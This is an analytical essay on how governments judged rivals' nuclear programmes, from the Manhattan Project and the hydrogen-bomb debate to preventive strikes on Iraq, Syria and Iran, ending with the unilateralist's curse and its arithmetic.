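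He was roughly right about the physicists but wrong about their government. Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build the bomb. Its officials thought a bomb would come too late to affect the war and would use labour and materials needed for other weapons. They also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed. The United States had much the same knowledge of the physics, but decided at about the same time to build a bomb.

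The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. It had a source inside Germany, it could follow the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, all too easily, and it saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. General Groves, who ran the American programme, the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he refused to treat this as final while some reports about German uranium remained unexplained.

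The Alsos mission, a group of scientists and soldiers, followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg (HistoryNet). He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their equipment.

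He was understandably slow to accept the good news. In *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), a discussion of a history of atomic espionage, the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that a false alarm about Germany did little harm, while missing a real bomb would have done enormous harm. But this counts only the effort wasted on a false alarm. The harm is much greater if the false alarm also brings atomic weapons into the world sooner.

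The break-even probability allows for both errors. Suppose that a German monopoly on the bomb would do 100 units of harm, an American bomb 10, and no bomb none. The United States should then build one if the chance of a German bomb is above 10%. Suppose also that the chance looked like 50% in 1942, and that spies would miss a large German project 20% of the time and correctly report nothing 95% of the time when there was none. One report of nothing would lower the chance to 17%, and a second, independent one would lower it to 4%. With these invented numbers, it makes sense to carry on after the first report but not after the second. Groves had no such stopping point, because he wanted every doubt removed.

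Rovner adds that the American effort to find out about the German bomb may have been short-sighted, because it existed only on the assumption that there might be one. Since 1943, Groves had controlled both the American bomb project and the intelligence on whether it was still needed.

### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined only to help deter Germany from using an atomic bomb. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes, he says he had persuaded himself that the Allies needed their own bomb only to threaten retaliation. He never imagined that they should use it, even against Germany.

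In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat says that Groves remarked at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. We have only Rotblat's word for the remark, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took charge. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russian soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, but he stayed on for some months. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical study, quotes his explanation that the Germans might still have found a shortcut.

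He also reasoned that if the bomb was taking the Americans this long, the Germans would not build one first. When he heard in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience, although his biographer Andrew Brown discusses other possible reasons for his departure.

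Rotblat thought the colleagues who stayed did so most commonly out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to argue about its future afterwards. Others agreed that the project should stop but were afraid for their careers. Most, in his opinion, had no moral scruples and were happy to let other people decide how to use their work. This is one man's recollection of conversations forty years earlier, so it can't show how common each motive was.

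Rotblat's departure could hardly have the side effect Glover had in mind, which was to encourage others to refuse. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still insisted that he not discuss his reason for leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The men in charge had found new reasons for the work. As early as June 1943, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they were thinking of using the bomb against Japan rather than Germany. Timothy McDonnell notes in Jackson and colleagues' roundtable that the work continued at the same pace after Alsos, with the Soviet Union replacing Germany as the main worry.

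A project can continue after its original purpose is gone, even if everyone involved is rational, because the cost of finishing it falls as the work proceeds. Suppose a bomb costs 100 units to build and 80 are already spent. Anyone with a use for it worth 30 will now pay the remaining 20, though that use would not have justified starting the project. When a government steps in to prevent one danger, it should therefore count against the decision anything else that it or its successors might do with the result.

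The United States was still fighting Japan in 1944, so none of this proves that it should have stopped work on the bomb then. But ending that war was a different purpose from deterring Hitler, and it deserved a separate decision. In July 1945, Szilard and about seventy other scientists petitioned the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender, but the petition never reached him. Saunders quotes Einstein as saying later that he "would have done nothing" if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

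The American bomb also helped create the next rival. Holloway says the Soviet atomic effort was small until August 1945. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned the Soviet effort into a crash programme.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a much more powerful weapon. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, and adding more fuel makes it more powerful, with no obvious limit. Physicists had worked on the theory for seven years without finding a workable design.

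The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists whether to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it in the committee's report of 30 October 1949. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

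The committee supported making more atomic bombs, adapting some for the battlefield, and testing whether a little fusion fuel could make them more efficient, so it wasn't trying to weaken the country. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. Its members agreed on giving up the Super and disagreed only about the terms.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide", because its only special advantage was that it could devastate a vast area. They also doubted that an American programme would deter the Soviet Union from starting one. If the Soviets built the Super and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also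 thought the United States could set an example by holding back, which might limit how destructive war became.

This argument hardly depends on a forecast of Soviet behaviour. If a Soviet Super would be only slightly more dangerous when the United States had none of its own, rushing to build one reduces expected harm only if the Soviets are almost certain to go ahead. Suppose the harm is 10 if only the Soviets build it, 9 if the Americans rush to build it first and 0 if nobody does. To justify rushing, the United States would need to be more than 90% sure that the Soviets would go ahead.

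The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they made their advice depend more on the Soviet response. They wanted the president to say that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the bomb. They thought the United States would very probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. The committee had noted that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, so a secret programme would eventually have to run a test. But a test comes late in development, so the United States might discover the cheating when it was already years behind.

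The physicist Edward Teller, who had promoted the Super for years, had rejected this kind of restraint in a letter to Fermi in October 1945. He wrote that if the bomb was possible, Americans could delay it by some years but not prevent it. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman in November 1949 that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. He wanted the United States to be as well armed as any possible enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb.

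In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed the second American weapons laboratory, summarizes the case for building the bomb. Its supporters expected the Soviets to build one sooner or later, so they thought holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other.

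Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, sided with Oppenheimer. Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. By one official's later account, the decisive meeting took a few minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. But Truman needed to know whether the Russians would build it even if the United States did not, and how bad that would be.

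The committee's opposition also weakened once the weapon looked practical. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Oppenheimer testified that the opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that a lawyer then reminded him he had signed a statement that the bomb "should never be produced". Oppenheimer also told the hearing that the design Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951 was so "technically sweet" that nobody could argue against trying it. This resembled the curiosity Rotblat had noticed at Los Alamos.

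### The Soviet side

The supporters were right that the Soviet Union was interested. In June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's decision, the Soviet government asked the physicist Igor Tamm to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and he included his student Andrei Sakharov in the group, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, had also given them information about the American research. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) says that the Soviet government gave the work high priority after its atomic test of August 1949.

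So Truman didn't start the Soviet programme, though he may have hurried it. The Soviet Council of Ministers formally ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb in February 1950, less than four weeks after his announcement. We can't tell how much of this was a reaction to the announcement.

The Americans tested a device called Mike in November 1952, with a force of 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT). In August 1953 the Soviets tested Sakharov's "Layer Cake", which alternated layers of fusion fuel and uranium. *The Soviet Response* gives its force as 0.4 megatons and points out that an aircraft could have carried it, whereas Mike was not a usable weapon. But the Layer Cake's design limited how powerful it could be made. In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a true superbomb, which had no such limit.

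Sakharov, who later became a dissident, thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing. In his 1990 memoirs, he wrote that Stalin and his circle would have seen it either as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have gone ahead in either case, to avoid a trap or to exploit a mistake.

His testimony is valuable evidence because by then he had good reason to wish that the race had never happened. Holloway's account of Stalin's diplomacy also supports it. The Americans hoped the bomb would make Stalin compromise, but he was so worried about seeming weak that he became more stubborn. Still, Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and did not take part in Stalin's decisions. Stalin also died in March 1953, before either side had a superbomb that an aircraft could carry, so we can't infer from Sakharov's judgement of him how Stalin's successors would have responded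 to an American offer.

### York's alternative histories

York assumes for the sake of argument that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. He asks how much worse off the United States would have been if it had followed the committee's advice until the Soviet test of August 1953 and then started a crash programme. He considers a "most probable" alternative, in which the Soviets take longer to find a design for a superbomb without the American example, and a "worst plausible" one, in which they find it as fast as they actually did.

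| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst of these cases, the United States would have been about five months behind. York thinks this would hardly have mattered, because it takes years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more factories. The United States would also have had a huge stock of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton one it tested in November 1952 as a backup for the Super. By later estimates, the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union had about 200.

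In return, there would have been some chance of avoiding superbombs altogether, or of delaying them until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, were in power. York puts that chance well below one half but thinks it was worth a small risk.

We can express his argument with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that American restraint would have prevented the superbomb, let preventing it be worth 100 units, and let D be the harm from starting late if restraint failed. Waiting is better when 100p > (1 − p)D, which means p > D/(100 + D). If D is 5, p must exceed only about 5%; if D is 50, it must exceed about 33%. York and Strauss disagree mostly about D. Sakharov's testimony concerns p, and if p was practically zero, taking even York's small risk would have achieved nothing except a possible delay.

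York wrote with hindsight, and several of his assumptions are open to question. He thinks the Soviets may have learned useful things from the fallout of the Mike test that they would not have known if the Americans had waited. But Sakharov recalled that a chemist accidentally poured their concentrated sample down the drain. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) reports that espionage helped early Soviet work but that Soviet physicists developed many important ideas on their own. Both points make York's worst plausible case more likely than he suggests, although knowing that Mike had worked may have encouraged the Soviets.

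York's timetable for the Americans may be too optimistic as well. Teller and Ulam had their crucial idea during calculations for a 1951 test that was a response to the Soviet bomb. If the United States had held back, it might have cancelled that test, and nobody can say when the idea would have come. York replies that by 1953 the Americans would have had much better computers and would have learned from smaller fusion experiments. Even so, an official in 1950 could not have known that if the United States started late, the two sides would finish within months of each other.

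There is also the political objection that a Soviet government with the first superbomb test behind it might have used the weapon to frighten Western Europe, however many atomic bombs each side had. York deals mainly with the military balance, on which he is persuasive. His reconstruction shows that a country can sometimes wait safely even when its rival will not, but it doesn't show that the Soviets would have held back.

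### The missile gap

A few years later, the United States badly overestimated the same rival. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November a panel of advisers warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the country might soon be vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack. By 1958, intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. That many might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

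In September 1961, helped by photographs from the new spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who was then working on nuclear war planning at RAND, later said that four missiles were actually in place. The United States had about forty. Khrushchev had helped cause the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

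Some American officials had doubted that the gap existed. The air force, which gave some of the highest estimates, stood to receive most of the new missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) notes that the government sidelined dissenting views from the army and navy and kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. It argues that better intelligence could have delayed the build-up of missiles that now leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

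The Soviets made a comparable mistake about the Americans in the 1970s. They assumed the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, though President Nixon had already ended the American programme. That assumption was part of the reason for their own secret programme, which included Biopreparat.

But governments sometimes underrate their rivals. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviets could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1951, and the Soviets tested one the following month. Wohlstetter (1974), who examined 51 official predictions, argued that after the missile gap the United States regularly underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would have. So a government can't correct its forecasts just by assuming that a rival is slower than it looks.

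### Evidence that could have told the cases apart

Truman's advisers, and Compton before them, relied mostly on what the rival was able to do. Several other kinds of evidence would have told them more about what it was going to do:

- **Factories and launch sites.** An atomic bomb needed plants so large that a country at war would have struggled to hide or afford them, and missiles needed launch sites that satellites could photograph. The lack of any such sign was good evidence about Germany in 1943 and about Soviet missiles in 1961. It would have meant little about the hydrogen bomb in 1950, when the Soviet programme still consisted largely of theorists doing calculations.
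- **What the leading scientists were doing.** Heisenberg was too easy to follow for a man running an urgent secret project. Outsiders had much less chance of finding out that Tamm's group had changed subjects in 1948.
- **How the rival judged the cost and the date.** German officials rejected the bomb because they expected it to come too late for the war. The Soviet Union had no such deadline, and it had just spent heavily on an atomic bomb in a ruined country. That was a strong reason to expect it to want the next weapon too.
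- **Who made the estimate.** Compton wanted a bigger programme and the air force wanted more missiles. British intelligence, which had no bomb factory of its own to defend, reached the right answer about Germany about a year before Groves's scientists did.
- **The response to an offer.** Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have tested Soviet intentions directly, and research could have continued while the United States waited for an answer. A refusal would have strengthened Strauss's case. Acceptance would have proved less, since Stalin could have signed and carried on in secret until he needed a test. Truman never made the offer.

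## Whether force bought time

A government can be right about its rival and still gain little by attacking. In 1963 American officials correctly expected China to test an atomic bomb within a few years and studied ways to destroy its nuclear facilities, but the United States let the test go ahead. Israel attacked reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and since June 2025 Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

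Careful supporters of such attacks claim only that the attacks buy time. To check this, we would have to know when the target would have got a bomb if nobody had attacked. Researchers still disagree about that even for the raid on Iraq, which happened more than forty years ago.

### The attack on China that never came

President Kennedy wanted to prevent or at least delay a Chinese nuclear bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show how seriously he took this goal. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". The director of the US arms control agency later recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese plants.

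Kennedy hoped to act with the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said having the bomb would make China more restrained.

The military options looked poor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unrealistic for the United States to act alone with open force. In September the son of Taiwan's leader proposed a commando raid, and Kennedy asked whether the Chinese wouldn't simply shoot down the planes. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack.

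Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, estimated in a detailed April 1964 study that an attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He saw a benefit in removing India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and possibly Japan's. But he expected a nuclear China to stay cautious, because the United States could strike China, which could not strike back at American territory. He concluded that the danger didn't justify an attack that would do serious political damage or carry high military risks.

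The Americans also didn't know what to bomb. China's first bomb used uranium enriched at a plant in Lanzhou, but they were sure it would use plutonium, and they thought a plant at Baotou contained the reactor that would make it. Baotou actually processed uranium. Johnson considered the Lanzhou plant unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish, although it had produced its first highly enriched uranium by mid-January 1964. Saboteurs from Taiwan could have wrecked Baotou without stopping enrichment at Lanzhou.

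On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed that letting China test a bomb was better than attacking without provocation, and he accepted their advice. He was running as the peace candidate in an election seven weeks away. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, but the ambassador already assumed China would get the bomb. China tested one on 16 October.

One adviser recalled that Kennedy had expected a Chinese test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. When the test came, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and most of Asia reacted calmly. American analysts had largely predicted how China would behave once it had the bomb, though they had been wrong about how it would make one. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good.

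Some of the fears were reasonable, though. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan followed in 1998, so nuclear weapons did spread from country to country as Washington had feared, though slowly. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, and Moscow threatened to attack China's nuclear sites. As with the missile gap, the American air force had made the most alarming forecast. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, cite a February 1961 memorandum in which the air force said China might test a bomb that year.

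### Osirak

In 1981 Israel attacked a single reactor, Osirak, which France had supplied to Iraq. Iraq said it was for research, but Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. According to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, Israel first tried and failed to persuade France and the United States to halt construction. In 1979 Israel bombed the reactor core in a French port, with only partial success. Iran bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, but did little damage.

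Israeli jets destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs".

Iraq never got a bomb, and many people credit the raid. An essay from the History News Network claims only that the raid bought Israel time without changing Saddam's mind. Even this assumes that the reactor would have led to a bomb. Sceptics say it was poorly suited to making plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was also inspecting it. If Iraq had misused the reactor, its foreign suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel.

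In *Revisiting Osirak*, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme. Until then, Iraqi scientists had been working towards the ability to make a bomb but had no firm order to build one. After the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar went on to lead the work on enriching uranium, which didn't depend on a French reactor and which Iraq hid from inspectors.

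The programme also grew, though by how much is uncertain. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* says that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and that work on the weapon itself had begun by 1987. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected, gave higher figures on CNN in 2003, saying the programme had grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza was then arguing for an invasion of Iraq, and some weapons experts thought he exaggerated. Braut-Hegghammer describes the programme as grossly inefficient but finds that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

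Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War stopped the programme, but air power achieved only part of this. Fuhrmann notes that many American bombs missed and that some sites survived because the United States didn't know about them. UN inspectors later found and dismantled much of the programme under ceasefire terms that Iraq had to accept because it had lost the war.

Defenders of the raid can argue that Saddam was already at war with Iran and might have ordered a secret programme anyway. If he would have, the raid gained several years by removing the reactor, but otherwise it gave him a reason to start. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a hesitant government has a 30% chance of building a bomb, which would take it five years. An attack delays the bomb to year ten but raises the chance to 80%.

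| Over the next 20 years | Expected years with a bomb if nobody attacks | Expected years with a bomb after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant government | 4.5 | 8 |
| Government certain to build one either way | 15 | 10 |

The attack delays the bomb by five years in both cases, but it makes things worse overall if the government was hesitant. It could still appeal to an attacker who cares mostly about the next ten years, because it would make even the hesitant government less likely to have a bomb in that period.

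### Syria

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. In his memoirs, which Fuhrmann quotes, Bush says the air force could easily have destroyed the reactor, but he feared "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning. Israel destroyed the reactor alone that September, before it had started operating.

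The blowback was mild. Few governments condemned the attack, and Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop inspectors from learning what had been there. Unlike Iraq, Syria isn't known to have started a larger secret programme. It had depended on a foreign partner and had far fewer nuclear specialists than Iraq. Israel also didn't publicly admit the attack until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could deny that he had lost a reactor and didn't have to avenge it.

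We can't tell how long the delay would have lasted. Syria fell into civil war in 2011, three and a half years after the raid, and Assad then had more urgent problems than a reactor. Islamic State later held the area around al-Kibar, and many people have argued that the raid kept a reactor out of its hands, a lucky result that nobody in 2007 could have planned for.

### Attacks across the cases

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. They include several less famous attacks:

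| Attack | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allied raids on the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany, 1942–44 | The first attempt failed, and bombing in November 1943 set production back a few months |
| Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant, from 1984 | Varying damage |
| American missiles on Iraq's Zaafaraniyah plant, 1993 | Greatly reduced one method of enrichment |
| American and British strikes on Iraq, 1998 | Apparently hit only one plant relevant to nuclear weapons |

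The Norwegian case shows how hard it is to assess success. The Allies thought the plant was the bottleneck in Germany's bomb programme. But Germany was no longer seriously trying to build a bomb, so the raids delayed a reactor project more than a weapon.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. An attack was more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. Possible retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter attackers.

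That last finding is surprising, because both worries came up in Washington in 1964. Fuhrmann himself writes that fear of the costs helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that fear of condemnation helped stop India from bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s. Perhaps these fears sometimes stop governments from carrying out an attack but don't keep them from considering one.

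The sample is also small. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and reproduced the estimated effect of past conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict is clearly associated with attacks, but the strength of the association is very uncertain. They didn't check whether the result holds under other reasonable analyses of the data.

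In 2011 the same two researchers studied 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 to see whether they worked. They found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's nuclear programme. Wartime attacks did worse, often because the bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to having a nuclear weapon, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

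Sixteen cases are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. Fuhrmann counts only four attacks outside an ongoing war, three of them on Iraq. States also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the average result probably overstates how well an attack on a harder target would work. Even an attack that delays a bomb may not be worthwhile, because it can make the target more determined to build one.

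China, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb after other governments considered attacking their nuclear programmes and decided against it. South Africa, whose programme the Soviet Union had wanted to attack with American help in the 1970s, built a few bombs and then dismantled them. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war with North Korea but instead made a deal, the Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. The deal then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Diplomacy therefore gained at least as much time there as Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China, without the danger of a war.

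### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Both governments said they wanted to stop Iran from building a nuclear bomb, which Iran has always denied wanting.

Officials disagreed from the start about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. President Trump said they had obliterated the main enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years, while Israel's atomic energy commission said it was many years.

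The damage to the buildings is less disputed. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be working at the time, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). But by the IAEA's estimate, Iran also had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, and most of the work of reaching that level comes before the 60% stage, so a fairly small hidden plant could do the rest.

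Iran's Mehr News Agency reports in *IAEA issues new report on Iran's nuclear program* (2026) that Trump has repeatedly said the strikes completely destroyed this uranium. In February 2026, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of it was intact, though nobody outside Iran has been able to check. Diplomats said much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan, which seem to have escaped destruction, and satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance. The United States was also demanding that Iran give the uranium up, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim.

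Before the attacks, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

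The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak has published in Persian, describes how inspection broke down. The agency withdrew all its inspectors for safety at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. On 20 November 2025, the agency's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

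A second war began on 28 February 2026 and also damaged nuclear sites. The IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but none of the other key sites. Iran says talks about inspections can't resume while Trump publicly threatens to attack again, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

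The IAEA said in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. Tabnak rightly points out that this doesn't prove any diversion. But the agency can't say where the 60% enriched uranium is, and Asharq Al-Awsat, citing Bloomberg, adds that it can't locate about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium either.

There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb. But American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran wasn't building one, so we can't count the seventeen months since the first attacks as a delay the attacks caused. Iran would need a long time to replace the plants it lost, but it might need much less time to make a few weapons if it has the uranium and a working plant that inspectors have never seen. Inspectors are also less likely to be able to warn Israel and the United States now than before the attacks.

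The second war came only eight months after the first. Trump has repeatedly said it was meant to stop Iran from making a nuclear weapon, which suggests he didn't think the first attacks had delayed Iran long enough. An attacker in this position may have to keep attacking, with worse information each time.

### When an attack didn't backfire

Syria is the clearest case in which an attack delayed a programme without making the target more determined. The programme depended on one unfinished reactor, Israel knew where it was, and the foreign partner that had helped build the reactor didn't replace it. Israel's silence about the attack also let Assad leave it unanswered without looking weak.

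Osirak was a single target too, but Iraq had scientists, oil money and another way to make bomb material. Begin had also defended the raid in public. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that attacks may halt a programme for a while but can worsen the danger if the target already has advanced nuclear skills. They can also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, as happened in Iraq in the 1980s. China in 1964 and Iran in 2025 had several plants and many trained people, and foreign intelligence agencies lacked important facts about both.

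Inspection after an attack makes a large difference. Iraq's programme didn't recover after 1991, when inspectors could search the country and destroy what the bombers had missed. But Iraq admitted the inspectors because it had lost a war. Iran hasn't accepted anything similar, and the attacks ended most of the inspections it had allowed.

The attacker also has to use the time it gains. If the United States had bombed China in 1964 and gained the four or five years that Robert Johnson expected, China might have tested its bomb in 1968 or 1969, when it was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and close to war with the Soviet Union. It would also have had an American attack to avenge.

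## Whose judgement should decide

In 2007 the United States refused to bomb Syria's reactor and Israel bombed it, so the more alarmed government decided for both. They differed partly because Israel had more to fear from Syria. But even when governments want the same outcome, the most alarmed one can decide for all of them if each is able to act alone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. This can happen even if none of the countries is selfish. A similar problem in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the winner tends to overpay because the person who most overrates an item usually bids the most.

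### The arithmetic

Suppose N actors are each considering an act and want to do it only if it would benefit everyone. Nobody knows its true value, so each actor estimates it and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

Say the act is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor mistakes the act for a good one if its error is above +1, which has a probability p of about 16%. The chance that one actor avoids the mistake is 1 − p, and the chance that all N avoid it is (1 − p)^N. So the chance that at least one goes ahead is

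1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Actors who could act alone | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

A good act, by contrast, would rarely go undone. If the act were worth +1, all four actors would have to wrongly reject it, and the chance of that is below 0.1%.

The risk therefore depends heavily on the number of actors. Horton, Smith and Keith thought that ten states could manage the aircraft for a large cooling programme but only two could resist outside pressure. The risk would be 82% with ten actors and 29% with two. It is also lower if the actors rely on the same research, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

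The curse works in reverse when any one actor can spoil a result that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify, and vetoes in the UN Security Council. If several states could each undo a cooling programme, the state that most overestimated the programme's dangers would decide, and too many good programmes would be stopped.

### Three remedies

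Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The simplest way to cancel it is for them to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. But they may still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act.

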